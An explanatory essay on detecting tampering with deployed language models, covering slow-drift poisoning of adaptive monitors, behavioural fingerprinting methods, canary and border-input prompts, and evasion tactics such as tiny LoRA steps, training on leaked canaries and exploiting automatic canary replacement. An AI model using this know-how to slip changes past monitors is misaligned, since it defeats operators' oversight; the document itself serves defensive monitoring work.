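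Many of the recorded attacks also went far outside the normal range. One reached 22.6 on a scale where normal readings run from 0 to 1. The simulated attacks changed a reading by at most 1 on a scale of the same width. The papers measure attack size differently, so these figures aren't directly comparable. In tests on artificial signals, though, both papers found that false values inside the normal range were easier to hide than values outside it.

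The studies also retrained their detectors somewhat differently. In the later study, each round continued training the existing model on the new poison and the last part of the training data, which may have given recent data more weight. The later detector's output layer, however, made the attack harder by keeping the output within twice the normal range. Neither paper varies these factors one at a time, so how much each contributed is unknown.

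Kravchik and Shabtai recommended modelling more sensors, after modelling four signals from the first tank had stopped two of the attacks. The later study's results undermine this advice, because it modelled the same four signals and its versions of those two attacks succeeded, in some settings with a single poisoning sample.

A tighter threshold and longer input sequences worked better. With a threshold of 0.1 and longer sequences, one of the seven attacks failed under both methods within the limit of 300 rounds. The threshold could have been as low as 0.05 without causing false alarms on the plant's data, so the default of 0.2 was four times as high as necessary. But these measures mostly delay the attacker. On artificial signals, Kravchik and colleagues could make the detector accept any target that its output layer allowed if they had unlimited rounds.

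### Face templates that update themselves

Some face-recognition systems have a problem much like that of a monitor checking a model's identity. They store a template of each user's face and, because faces age, add new images when they recognise the user with high confidence. Biggio, Fumera and colleagues showed in *Poisoning adaptive biometric systems* (2012) that an attacker could gradually poison the templates of a simple PCA-based system, either to impersonate a user or to lock that user out.

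An earlier attack assumed one template per user and an attacker with the best possible knowledge of the system. Biggio, Didaci and colleagues (2013), in *Poisoning attacks to compromise face templates*, made it work with several templates per user, other matching methods and more realistic attackers. The attacker presents a series of fake faces to the camera and can eventually pass as the victim without any disguise.

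*Biometric Backdoors* (Lovisotto, Eberz and Martinovic, 2020) assumed an even more limited attacker, who has no digital access to the sensor and doesn't know the victim's template or the system's acceptance threshold. Starting from their own template, the attacker makes a series of intermediate samples that get progressively closer to the victim's. The study used four face-recognition models, including FaceNet and VGG16.

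By the end of this attack, the reference has widened to cover both faces, so the system accepts the attacker as well as the legitimate user. This defeats the freeze-and-revert rule, because the legitimate user still gets in. Kravchik and colleagues applied the same condition to the water-plant attacks, counting one as successful only if the poisoned detector raised no false alarms on normal data. A single average with a fixed radius can't widen like this. An operator whose reference can widen should also keep examples of changes the monitor should reject, and check that it still rejects them.

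### When more poison works less well

An attacker can also send too much malware. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, August 2026) tested malware scanners that have two parts. A classifier labels each program as harmful or harmless. A drift detector then ranks the programs by how much they differ from the training data, and an analyst inspects the top 500 of the month's 4,000 to 6,000. To succeed, the attacker's malware has to look harmless to the classifier and stay out of the top 500.

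The attacker knows a tenth of the training data and contributes harmless programs that carry a hidden pattern. The programs are correctly labeled, so they don't look suspicious. After the scanner retrains, malware with the same pattern should pass as harmless. Against the classifier alone, adding poisoned programs raised the attack's success rate or made little difference. In the weakest version of the attack on Windows programs, the rate rose from 87.1% with 100 poisoned programs to 91.3% with 1,000. When the attack also had to evade the drift detector, adding poisoned programs could lower its success rate.

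Yang and colleagues trace this to how the drift detector learns. CADE, one of the detectors they tested, uses an autoencoder to map each program to a point in a small space, then measures that point's distance from the centre of its class. Training pulls harmless programs together, but it also requires the network to keep enough detail to reconstruct each one. Room near the centre is limited, so as more poisoned programs are added, the network has to spread them out to tell them apart, and it learns to put programs with the hidden pattern further away. In one test with an 8-dimensional space, their average distance from the centre roughly doubled, from 1.15 with 100 poisoned programs to 2.33 with 1,000. With 128 dimensions, it hardly changed.

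A running mean always moves towards a new point that it accepts, but a network that relearns its whole representation can move in a direction the attacker doesn't want. The speed formulas for running means therefore don't apply to these detectors. The effect is not a reliable defence, because an attacker who knows about it can send fewer samples. The experiment also tested only a single retraining, using only the attacker's additions, so it doesn't show what would happen over a series of small steps.

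### The missing test on language models

As of December 2026, no one appears to have published an experiment that runs a slow drift attack against a monitor of language-model fingerprints. The fine-tuning test by Chauvin and colleagues measured sensitivity to a single change, so it doesn't show whether a long series of smaller changes could gradually shift an adaptive reference.

The water-plant studies are probably the nearest substitute, because the attacker controls every reading from the falsified sensor. But the other sensors in those studies stayed accurate, whereas an edited system prompt can affect every canary at once. On the other hand, the attacker could set the false water level exactly, and a model's answers are much harder to control. The existing experiments can't show which difference matters more.

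An operator could use an open model to test how well a particular monitor detects slow drift. They would change the model in small steps towards a forbidden behaviour, let the monitor's reference update as it would in service, and record how far the behaviour had moved when the first alarm went off. Repeating the same steps with a fixed reference would show how much of that distance was due to the updating.

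## Taking a behavioural fingerprint of a live model

A monitor that measures a model's behaviour more precisely can use a tighter tolerance, which forces an attacker to take smaller steps. The available methods differ greatly in precision and even more in price.

### The procedure

The operator first picks a set of prompts and uses it for every comparison. The set can range from a single one-letter prompt to several thousand requests. Some methods fit the prompts to the model, while *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) uses the same set for every model.

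Next come the settings: the temperature, the maximum answer length, and top-p, which limits the draw to the likeliest tokens. These have to stay the same too, because changing them can look like changing the model. Hu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *DISTDNA*, measured this for 41 models on a scale from 0 to 1. Lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.8 moved a model's answers by 0.975 on average, while two different models from the same family were 0.943 apart. (The scale is crowded at the top. Two samples from the same model at the same settings came out 0.728 apart.)

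The operator then sends each prompt several times, because the model may answer the same prompt differently each time. With a fixed number of queries, repeating a few prompts can work better than sending many prompts once. When Hu and colleagues used 80 answers to identify a model among 30 candidates, they were right 92.4% of the time with 80 prompts sent once each, and 99.8% of the time with 5 prompts sent 16 times each. But five prompts cover very little of what a model does, so they may miss an attacker's changes to the rest of its behaviour.

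The monitor must then convert the answers into numbers, such as a word count, a yes or no for refusal, or a set of logprobs. The choice of measure limits what the monitor can detect. If it records only length, it will miss a change of tone that doesn't affect length.

Finally, a two-sample test compares the new numbers with the reference. It usually gives a p-value, which is the probability of a difference at least this large if nothing has changed.

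### A permutation test by hand

Several of the methods below calculate a p-value with a permutation test, which is simple enough to do on paper. Suppose an operator sent a prompt four times on the day of approval and got answers of 50, 52, 53 and 57 words. Today the same prompt, sent four times, gets answers of 55, 58, 60 and 63 words. The averages are 53 and 59, a gap of 6 words.

If the model hasn't changed, all 70 ways of dividing the eight answers into two groups of four were equally likely. Swapping the 57 and the 55 gives averages of 52.5 and 59.5, a gap of 7. The only other splits with a gap of 6 or more are the real one and the mirror images of both, in which the groups trade places. So 4 of the 70 splits have a gap at least as large as the real one, and the p-value is 4/70, or 5.7%. This is above the usual threshold of 5%, so there is no alarm.

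Even if every answer today had been longer than every earlier one, the p-value would have been 2/70, or 2.9%. That is the lowest p-value four answers a side can give, so an operator who wants false alarms to be rare needs more answers. Twenty answers can be split into two groups of ten in 184,756 ways, and software typically tries a thousand or so random splits instead of all of them.

The test doesn't require the numbers to follow any particular distribution, but it assumes that the old and new answers are interchangeable if the model hasn't changed. That assumption is false if all the old answers came from one type of GPU and all the new ones from another. Collecting each sample over several hours makes such a split less likely.

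### Methods that need only text

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare whole answers. They count the positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same token, and combine the counts into a distance called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD = average match within the reference + average match within the live sample − 2 × average match between the two

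(Strictly, this is the squared distance.) If the model hasn't changed, answers match across the two samples about as well as they do within each sample, so the result is close to zero. A simpler test would look for identical answers, but a small sample of 50-token answers may not contain any.

Gao and colleagues tested models with 25 prompts, each asking the model to continue a snippet of Wikipedia, and collected ten answers to each prompt. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the test's median power (the chance of detecting a real change) was 77.4% against quantised and watermarked versions of five open models. The test was much worse at telling 16-bit models from the 32-bit originals. It also detected fine-tuning more than half the time after 42 training steps, even when the training data was code and the test prompts were from Wikipedia.

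In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) got much worse results from the same test with similar prompts. Its power stayed below 20% against quantised versions of three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. With larger models, the test did no better than chance when a provider sent a fifth of requests to the quantised version. The team also trained text classifiers on 10,000 answers per model version, but these couldn't tell quantised models from the originals either.

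Matching by position can also miss changes in which words appear together. Suppose a model answers "yes, safe" half the time and "no, unsafe" the other half, and an attacker changes these answers to "yes, unsafe" and "no, safe". Each word is as common in each position as before, so the MMD is zero.

*You've Changed* (Dima, Foulds and colleagues, 2025) measures style instead, recording features of each text such as its word count, sentiment and variety of vocabulary. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test then compares each feature in two collections of text by finding the largest gap between its two cumulative distributions.

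To measure sensitivity, they started with texts from one OpenAI model and replaced a fixed share at each step with texts from its successor, until only the successor's were left. They compared each collection with the next. Word count was the best single feature, and the table gives the share of steps that word count detected.

| Share replaced at each step | 11,000 texts | 22,000 texts |
|---|---|---|
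| 4% | 100% | 100% |
| 3% | 97% | 100% |
| 2% | 0% | 84% |
| 1% | 0% | 0% |

None of the features Dima and colleagues tested detected any of the 1% steps, although a hundred such steps replace the model completely. They weren't studying attacks, but a monitor that compares each sample with the previous one makes the same comparison. With 22,000 texts and the first collection as a fixed reference, the word count should have revealed the change by about the third step.

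The method can also detect an edited system prompt. Dima and colleagues had Llama 3 write 3,000 book reviews, then added a line to its system prompt telling it to ignore the statement that it was the darkest and saddest LLM ever. Individual reviews still looked normal, but average sentiment fell from 0.584 to 0.420 on a scale from −1 to 1, and the test easily detected the difference. Oddly, a line about being the brightest and happiest LLM also lowered the average, to 0.480.

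### Comparing with a local copy

Someone who can run a copy of the approved model can collect as many reference answers as they like without paying the provider. Customers can do this only for models whose weights are public. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) send each of 100 prompts once to the API and 100 times to the local copy.

They then use the local model to score every answer. Each token's rank is 1 if it was the local model's most likely next token, 2 if it was the second most likely, and so on. An answer's score is the average logarithm of these ranks, so an answer with many unlikely tokens scores high.

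For each prompt, they rank the API's answer among the 100 local ones and record its position on a scale from 0 to 1. If the models are the same, the API's answer is one more draw and is equally likely to fall anywhere, so the positions for all 100 prompts should spread evenly across the scale. An altered model's positions tend to bunch, for example near the top if it often picks words to which the approved model assigns low probability. The Cramér–von Mises test, a standard statistical test, measures how uneven the positions are.

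Ranking scores within each prompt greatly improves detection. When Zhu and colleagues instead pooled the same scores across prompts and ran a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, it almost never detected a 4-bit version of Google's Gemma model.

They averaged each test's power over every share of requests going to the altered model, from none to all. The rank test scored 0.86 to 0.90 when they hid a jailbreak (a prompt meant to disable a model's safety training) in the system prompt, while MMD scored 0.75 to 0.82. The rank test scored 0.39 to 0.64 for 4-bit models, but only about 0.05 for 8-bit versions of Gemma and Mistral, no better than the false-alarm rate. MMD also failed on these 8-bit models, which supports Cai and colleagues' doubts about detecting mild quantisation from text.

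The rank test is also less affected than MMD by trivial formatting differences. One provider's API left out the space at the start of each answer, which shifted every character by one place. MMD then reported a difference every time, but the rate fell to 21% once Zhu and colleagues put the space back.

### Logprob tracking

Some APIs return logprobs, usually for the 5 to 20 most likely tokens at each position. Logprobs are much more informative than the text, since a token's probability can fall from 60% to 59% without visibly changing a handful of answers. Chauvin and colleagues use them in a method called logprob tracking. They send the prompt "x", request a single token of output, and ignore which token the model picks.

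They repeat this N times for the reference and N times for the live model, then average each token's logprob within each sample. A token is sometimes missing from a reply because it didn't make the list. They then give it the lowest logprob in that reply, since its true value can't be higher. The test statistic is the mean absolute difference between the averages:

S = (|a₁ − b₁| + |a₂ − b₂| + … + |aₙ − bₙ|) / n

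Here aᵢ is the average logprob of token i in the reference, bᵢ is its average in the live sample, and n is the number of different tokens seen. Suppose three tokens average −0.50, −1.20 and −3.00 in the reference and −0.53, −1.14 and −3.03 in the live sample. The absolute differences are 0.03, 0.06 and 0.03, so S, their mean, is 0.04. The signed differences would cancel out. A permutation test, which shuffles whole replies between the samples, shows whether 0.04 is more than the usual fluctuation.

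Fine-tuning and quantisation typically alter all of a model's weights, so they shift its probabilities slightly on almost any prompt. This is why the one-letter prompt "x" is enough to detect a change made for an unrelated purpose. Chauvin and colleagues tried 16 prompts, and the longest, at 33 tokens, did only about 1% better than "x".

The main drawback is that many endpoints don't return logprobs. Chauvin and colleagues could reach 710 endpoints through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, but only 164 (23%) returned them. The method also misses changes that affect only later tokens, such as a setting that makes answers end sooner.

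### The TinyChange benchmark

Chauvin and colleagues also built a benchmark called TinyChange to measure how small a change each method can detect. It makes 58 altered versions of a model in several ways:

- **Fine-tuning** on 1 to 512 examples, one per step, taken from real conversations with GPT-4. One set of versions uses ordinary fine-tuning, and another uses LoRA, a cheaper method.
- **Pruning**, which sets between about 0.1% and 100% of the weights to zero.
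- **Random noise** of varying strength, added to every weight.

They applied it to five open models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, which gave 290 altered models. They tested each altered model against its original 1,000 times, with ten answers per prompt from each model. They also tested each original against itself 1,000 times. They mixed the test prompts with other traffic to make the logprobs fluctuate as they would on a busy server.

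| Method | AUC (95% interval) | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Logprob tracking | 0.915 (0.864–0.958) | $0.14 |
| 100 multiple-choice algebra questions | 0.878 (0.802–0.944) | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 (0.612–0.731) | $146 |

The costs are at GPT-4.1's prices. Judging by the token counts, they are for sending each prompt once an hour, so a sample of ten takes ten hours to collect. Collecting ten every hour would cost ten times as much, which is still only about $1.40 a year for logprob tracking.

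The accuracy intervals for logprob tracking and the algebra questions overlap, so the price difference is much clearer than the difference in accuracy. Logprob tracking was much better at detecting the smallest changes. It reliably detected pruning of 0.1% of the weights, while the algebra questions needed about 6% of the weights to be pruned and Model Equality Testing needed half of them.

TinyChange has no quantised models or edited system prompts. The prompt comes after any system prompt, so editing the system prompt should also shift the logprobs for "x", but the benchmark doesn't test this. This gap is significant because all three Grok incidents involved the chatbot's instructions.

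### What an AUC of 0.915 means

AUC stands for area under the curve, where the curve plots the share of real changes detected against the share of false alarms as the threshold varies. It equals the probability that a random test result from an altered model scores higher than a random one from an unaltered model. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect test gives 1.

An operator can't use most of the thresholds that go into this average. A monitor that runs every hour makes 8,760 tests a year, so even a 1% false-alarm rate means about 88 false alarms. Suppose the scores follow two bell curves of equal width, far enough apart to give an AUC of 0.915. The test then detects these shares of real changes:

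| False-alarm rate | False alarms a year | Changes detected by one test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 88 | 35% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9 | 12% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 4% |

Real scores may differ from this example, and a lasting change gets tested again every hour. But the example shows that a test can have a high AUC and still miss most changes at a usable threshold. TinyChange ran only 1,000 tests of each unaltered model, too few to measure how well logprob tracking works at a false alarm rate of 1 in 10,000.

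The average also covers changes of very different sizes. An AUC of 0.915 could mean the test always detects 83% of the altered models and does no better than guessing on the other 17%. An attacker would try to make changes like those in the 17%.

### Why LoRA is harder to detect

All three methods struggled with LoRA. Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts every weight in a model. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) leaves these alone and trains a pair of much smaller matrices, whose product it adds to the original weights. This restricts the change to a few directions, so it tends to be smaller. Chauvin and colleagues measured how far each method moved the weights of a model with half a billion parameters:

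| Training steps | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.3 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 16 | 9.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 256 | 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.5 × 10⁻³ |

One LoRA step moved the weights about 3,000 times less than one full step, and it took 256 LoRA steps to move them as far as one full step. An attacker could therefore use LoRA to split a change into very small steps, which suits an attack on an adaptive reference. Logprob tracking can detect one full step, so with an anchor it should start to detect the change after a few hundred LoRA steps, if distance is a fair guide to detectability.

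However, a change too small to detect may also be too small to help the attacker. LoRA training can also be detected. Zhu and colleagues trained models with LoRA at a learning rate 100 times higher, and their rank test detected the change from text alone within the first pass through 500 examples.

### Fingerprints that name the model

Other fingerprints identify which known model is behind an API, and are designed to ignore some differences. Hu and colleagues published DISTDNA in November 2026 to identify the exact model when the temperature and top-p are unknown. They send 20 prompts four times each and use a separate model to turn each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They then compare the answers to each prompt by MMD and choose the known model with the nearest fingerprint. Because the settings are unknown, they store eight fingerprints per model, each taken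 at different settings. The method picked the right model out of 115 in 81.3% of cases, or 89.9% with a trained classifier.

Matching a model to the nearest one on a list works well for exposing a provider that sells one model under another's name. It has a serious weakness for tamper detection, because an altered model isn't on the list and its nearest match will probably be the approved model it came from. Hu and colleagues tested unlisted models using a distance limit that accepted 95% of the listed ones. The limit also accepted 83.5% of the unlisted models as listed, and a trained filter only cut this to 52.2%. These were separate models, and a slightly altered copy would be even closer to the listed original.

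*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), an audit of services that resell access to well-known models, used both an identity fingerprint and Model Equality Testing. It cautions that passing the equality test doesn't certify that a service is faithful, because the test covers only the sampled prompts.

### Choosing a method

The choice of fingerprint usually depends on access to the model. An operator who runs the model can normally get logprobs from the serving software, even if the public API doesn't return them, but customers can get them only if the provider returns them. In March 2025, according to Cai and colleagues, OpenAI and DeepSeek returned logprobs for up to 20 tokens, while Anthropic and Amazon Bedrock returned none. Without logprobs, the cheapest option may be border inputs, which are prompts for which two or more next tokens are almost exactly tied. *Token-Efficient Change Detection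 in LLM APIs* (2026) reports that border inputs, which need only the model's text output, gave results on TinyChange close to those of logprob tracking, at a thirtieth of the cost of the next best text-only method.

| Access | Method | Small changes it has detected | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logprobs | Logprob tracking | One step of full fine-tuning | About $0.14 a year for hourly readings |
| Text and a local copy | Rank-based uniformity test | Hidden jailbreak prompts, some 4-bit quantisation | 100 API answers and 10,000 local ones per test |
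| Text only | Border inputs | Close to logprob tracking on TinyChange | A thirtieth of the next best text-only method |
| Text only | Model Equality Testing | 42 steps of full fine-tuning, more than half the time | 250 API answers per test, usually under $1 |
| Text only, in bulk | Word counts and other features | 3% of answers coming from another model | At least 11,000 answers |

Where logprobs are available, logprob tracking is cheap enough to run alongside any other test, and if it proves too sensitive, a team can confirm its alarms with a slower test. For an operator mainly worried about edited system prompts, the rank-based test has the best direct evidence. A customer of a closed model has no authentic copy to compare with and can only test whether the model has changed since an earlier sample, so it is worth collecting a large sample on the first day and keeping it.

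## Choosing, protecting and replacing canary prompts

Most prompts make poor canaries because their answers stay the same after small changes to the model. Someone could retrain a model a good deal before it stopped naming Paris as the capital of France. An operator needs prompts whose answers shift when the model changes only slightly, and there are systematic ways to find them.

### Sensitive samples

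The idea comes from work on image classifiers. In *Sensitive-Sample Fingerprinting of Deep Neural Networks* (2019), He, Zhang and Lee consider a customer who uploads a classifier to a cloud host and later wants to check it through the API. Asking the host for a hash wouldn't settle much because, as they pointed out in *VerIDeep* (2018), a dishonest host can return the original model's hash while serving a different model.

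Their method is easiest to see in a model with a single weight w, whose output is w × x. If someone raises w by 0.01, the output for x = 1 rises by 0.01, but the output for x = 10 rises by 0.1. The second input is ten times as sensitive. For a real network, He and colleagues define the sensitivity of an input x as

S(x) = ‖∂f(W, x)/∂W‖²

Here W is the weights and f(W, x) is the list of outputs for input x. S is the sum of the squared rates at which each output changes with each weight. Because S includes every weight, the owner doesn't have to guess which ones an attacker will change. The owner starts from an ordinary photo and adjusts its pixels to raise S, stopping before the picture looks odd.

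One picture is rarely enough. If a neuron outputs zero for that picture, small changes to the weights it feeds into don't change the answer. He and colleagues therefore generate many pictures and select a few that together activate as many neurons as possible.

In one test, they altered a traffic-sign classifier so that it read stop signs as 100 km/h speed limits. They needed 155 ordinary pictures, but only three sensitive ones, to reduce the chance of missing the change to one in 10,000. Compression was harder to detect: the test missed a compressed model 49% of the time with one sensitive picture and 0.04% of the time with eight. There were no false alarms, because an unaltered classifier always gives the same picture the same label. An unaltered language model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so later researchers had to change the test as well as the inputs.

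### Finding sensitive prompts for language models

*ESF* (Bai, Hu and colleagues, 2025) adapts the method to language models. Maximising the full gradient is slow for a model with billions of weights, so ESF uses a shortcut based on the model's last step. In that step, the model multiplies a list of internal numbers by a final set of weights to get a score for each possible token. As in the one-weight model, a change in the weights moves the scores further when the internal numbers are larger, so ESF searches for prompts that make those numbers as large as possible. For a model with 7 billion parameters, this took 147 seconds per prompt, compared with 509 for the full gradient.

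(Larger numbers also widen the gaps between the tokens' scores, so they don't guarantee that the answer will change. The case for ESF rests on its test results more than on this argument.)

To allow for randomness, ESF records the 50 most likely first tokens for each prompt and raises an alarm if a live answer starts with anything else. Bai and colleagues tested it on five open models that they had fine-tuned, backdoored or quantised. A single prompt detected the changes at least 43.4% of the time, and five prompts together did so at least 99.2% of the time. Detection improved when the prompts differed widely from one another in the model's internal representations. Two prompts chosen this way detected one kind of backdoor 88.2% of the time, against 61.6% for two chosen at random.

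The unaltered models caused no false alarms as long as the server drew only from the top 50 tokens. When it drew from the top 100, the false-alarm rate was 11.2% with one prompt and 2.8% with five. The 2.8% is probably too low, because ESF raises an alarm if any of the five prompts triggers one, so five should cause at least as many false alarms as one.

ESF also ignores changes in how often each of the 50 recorded tokens comes up. RESF, which Hu and colleagues published later the same year, tests for those too. It chooses prompts by maximising

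J(x) = S(x) − λH(x)

H(x) is the entropy of the first token, −Σ p ln p, summed over all possible tokens. It is zero if the model always starts with the same token and grows as the probability spreads out. S(x) is now the size of the gradient of H, or how fast the entropy changes as the weights change. The constant λ sets the balance between the two terms.

The first term favours prompts whose answers shift easily, and the second favours prompts whose answers are stable while the model is unchanged. These aims conflict to some extent, because a token with a probability close to 1 is hard to change. Combining the terms worked best. Against one poisoned model, a single prompt had a detection rate of 64% when Hu and colleagues maximised only sensitivity, 43% when they minimised only entropy, and 89% when they did both.

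Only someone with the weights can run either search. RESF takes about eight hours on two GPUs to produce 100 prompts for a 7-billion-parameter model.

### Separating tampering from a change of temperature

Suppose the approved model starts its answer to a probe with "Yes" 60% of the time, "Sure" 30% and "No" 10%. If the server's temperature changes, each probability pᵢ becomes

qᵢ = pᵢ^β / Σ pⱼ^β

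where β depends on the new temperature. With β = 2, the shares become 78%, 20% and 2%. No temperature can put "Sure" ahead of "Yes", so if the live model prefers "Sure", something else has changed.

RESF uses this in a two-stage test. The first stage checks for tokens that aren't on the recorded list. If the unlisted tokens had a combined probability of 0.1%, the test raises an alarm when one appears in the first 11 answers, which happens about 1% of the time with an unaltered model.

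From the 30th answer, the second stage finds the β that best fits the answers so far, then uses a chi-squared test to compare each token's count with the count that β predicts. It repeats this after every answer up to the 100th. That makes 71 tests, so the method divides its allowed false-alarm rate of 5% by 71 to set the threshold for each.

Hu and colleagues recorded their references at a temperature of 0.7. The false-alarm rate for a single prompt was 1.53% when the server used the same temperature and 2.12% when it used 1.0. Lower temperatures caused fewer false alarms but let more tampering go undetected. At 0.1, five prompts still detected the poisoned models more than 84% of the time.

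The best-known result is for light LoRA tuning. After 10 training steps on poisoned data, one prompt detected the change 37.65% of the time, and five prompts detected it 98.80% of the time. If the five were independent and any one could raise the alarm, the rate should be about 91%. Either the prompts detect different changes, or the five-prompt test combines their answers in a more powerful way.

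### An error in RESF's false-alarm bound

Hu and colleagues also offer a mathematical guarantee, Proposition 5.1, but it is wrong. They claim that the chance of an unaltered model giving a token other than its most likely one is at most H / ln |V|, where |V| is the number of tokens in the vocabulary.

A model that chooses between two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 is a counterexample. The entropy is

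−0.9 ln 0.9 − 0.1 ln 0.1 = 0.325

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, ln |V| is 10.8, so the bound is 0.03. The true chance of a mismatch is 0.1, more than three times as high.

For a given entropy, mismatches are most likely when the remaining probability is concentrated on a few tokens, as in the example. The proof wrongly assumes that the worst case is an even spread over all the other tokens. That is the best case, because spreading the probability out adds a lot of entropy, so mismatches must be less likely to keep the entropy the same.

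A correct bound is easy to find. Entropy is the average of −ln p, and no token has a smaller −ln p than the most likely one. The most likely token's probability is therefore at least exp(−H), and the chance of a mismatch is at most

1 − exp(−H)

In the example this gives 0.28, which is valid but loose. Low entropy still limits mismatches, but the guarantee is roughly ten times weaker than the paper's. The measured false-alarm and detection rates don't depend on the proposition, because they come from running the two-stage test on real models.

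### Border inputs

Someone without the weights can look for border inputs instead. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (ICML 2026) describes a method for this, Black-Box Border Input Tracking (B3IT), which needs only the first token of each answer.

Near-ties are useful because of how temperature works. A model gives every token a score z. If tokens A and B are in the lead, then at temperature T

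probability of A / probability of B = exp((z_A − z_B) / T)

Suppose the two scores are equal, and a small change to the model raises A's score by 0.01. At temperature 1, A's share rises from 50% to 50.25%, and it would take more than 100,000 answers to notice. At temperature 0.001, A's share rises to 99.995%, and a handful of answers is enough. But if A had already been ahead by 1, the model at temperature 0.001 would always have answered A, before and after the change.

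For two tokens, the paper's formula for the squared signal-to-noise ratio comes down to

p(1 − p)(d / T)²

where p is A's probability and d is how far the change moves the gap between the scores. In a tie, p(1 − p) stays at 1/4, so halving the temperature makes the ratio four times as large, and it grows without limit as T approaches zero. If there is no tie, p(1 − p) shrinks exponentially and the signal disappears. The paper proves the same for any number of tied tokens and almost any direction of change in the weights.

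Some prompts get different answers even at temperature zero, because rounding makes some token scores equal and batching noise can swap the order of near-ties. Without rounding, exact ties should almost never happen.

B3IT finds border inputs by trial and error. It sends each of many very short prompts three times at the lowest temperature and keeps those that get more than one answer. The search misses some border inputs because a true two-way tie gives three identical answers a quarter of the time. But sending each prompt more often would take more requests per border input found unless over three quarters of all prompts were border inputs, and they are much rarer than that. Among 20,000 prompts, the researchers found between 105 and 1,182, depending on the model. On 131 commercial endpoints, 1,000 prompts were enough to find at least one border input in 73% of cases.

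In the TinyChange tests, B3IT used five border inputs, with 50 reference answers and three live answers for each. It reached an AUC of 0.9, and hourly checks cost $2.2 a year at GPT-4.1's prices. The next best text-only method had an AUC of 0.61 at the same yearly cost and reached 0.88 at $67 a year. For models altered by a single step of fine-tuning, B3IT's AUC was still 0.87.

The operator should use exactly the same temperature for the reference and every later check. In *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs*, Chauvin describes an unexplained result from 93 endpoints. As the temperature approached zero, the number of requests needed to find a border input approached a limit, but at exactly zero many providers' endpoints behaved differently. A reference recorded at 0.001 may therefore be wrong for checks at 0.

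### Why B3IT averages several prompts

The paper's theory uses a strict rule, which raises an alarm if any token appears in the reference answers but not the live ones, or the other way round. This works badly with only three live answers. If two tokens are tied, the chance that all three answers are the same is

2 × (1/2)³ = 25%

The 50 reference answers almost certainly include both tokens, so an unaltered model would set off the alarm in a quarter of all checks, or about six times a day with hourly checks. With five prompts, the strict rule causes even more false alarms, because any one of the prompts can trigger the alarm.

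In the experiments, B3IT instead measures how far apart the two sets of answers are. For each prompt, it adds up the absolute differences between each token's share of the reference answers and its share of the live answers, then halves the total. It averages the results over the five prompts. If the reference is an even split, three identical live answers give a distance of 0.5, and a two-to-one split gives 0.17. The average can reach 0.5 only if all five prompts get three identical answers.

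| Rule, with three live answers per prompt | Chance of a false alarm per check |
|---|---|
| Strict rule, one prompt | 25% |
| Strict rule, any of five prompts | 76% |
| Average distance over five prompts reaches 0.5 | 0.1% |
| Average distance over five prompts reaches 0.43 | 1.6% |

These figures assume perfect ties and independent answers. If a border input gives one token 90% of the time, three identical answers are normal, but the strict rule would raise an alarm in 73% of checks. The distance handles this better because three identical answers then differ from the reference by only 0.1.

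Independence is harder to ensure. At temperature zero the variation comes largely from batching, so requests sent together may get the same answer because they were batched in similar ways. At quiet times, when batches are small, a tie could even seem to disappear. An operator can reduce this risk by spreading the requests out and recording the reference at both busy and quiet times.

### Border inputs and slow drift

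No one seems to have tested border inputs against a slow drift attack, but their behaviour suggests that they would show a clear change early if the reference is fixed. An attacker who lowers a model's refusal rate by one point a day would stay within a 3-point tolerance for three days. But the first day's change would probably break several ties, because the attacker must alter the weights or the instructions, and either would also shift the scores of unrelated tokens.

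An adaptive reference would lose this advantage. Suppose the model's answers to a border input were split evenly between A and B, and after the attacker's first step the model always answers A. If the reference copies recent answers, "always A" soon becomes normal. The prompt is no longer near a tie, so it is now about as insensitive as the question about Paris, and the attacker's next steps will probably not change the model's answer to it.

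Even with a fixed reference, border inputs show only that something has changed. Once a tie breaks, the answer is usually the same whether the attacker has taken one step or a thousand, and a harmless software update can break the tie just as easily. An operator therefore also needs canary prompts that measure the behaviour they care about, such as a refusal rate, to see how far it has moved from the reference.

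Border inputs also need replacing after every real change. When customers use B3IT, it searches for border inputs on the live system, and *KBF* (2026) lists it among methods that compare an endpoint with its own past. If the live model has been altered, the new border inputs are ties in that altered model. The tampering then becomes part of the new reference, and undoing it will raise an alarm. If the operator's software automatically replaces broken border inputs, an attacker can take a step, wait for the replacement and take another.

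Searching on a trusted copy avoids this, but the copy has to run on the same hardware and software, at the same numerical precision. The B3IT study compared endpoints that served the same model through different providers. Prompts that were border inputs on one endpoint had 2.4 times the odds of being border inputs on the other, compared with other prompts. If 2% of prompts are border inputs, that raises the chance only to about 5%, so most border inputs don't carry over.

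### Keeping the prompts secret

An attacker who has the actual prompts can train the altered model to keep giving the recorded answers. Bai and colleagues tested this by splitting their pool of prompts in half and training the altered model on one half. The detection rate for a single leaked prompt eventually fell to zero, while the rate for the other half dropped only slightly.

Knowing the method helps an attacker much less. In a test by He and colleagues, an attacker generated new sensitive pictures and trained the altered classifier to label them correctly. This made the tampering easier to detect, because the extra training moved the model further from the original. The chance that one of the customer's own pictures would fail to reveal the change fell from 12.3% to 4.8%.

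Both ESF and RESF assume that a trusted third party stores the prompts and gives them to anyone who wants to check the model. In ESF, the owner makes a pool of 500 prompts, and the third party gives them out in groups that work well together. An attacker can request prompts too, and an operator who only wants to monitor their own system has no reason to share them. The recorded answers need at least as much protection as the prompts, because an attacker who can edit them doesn't need to change the model slowly.

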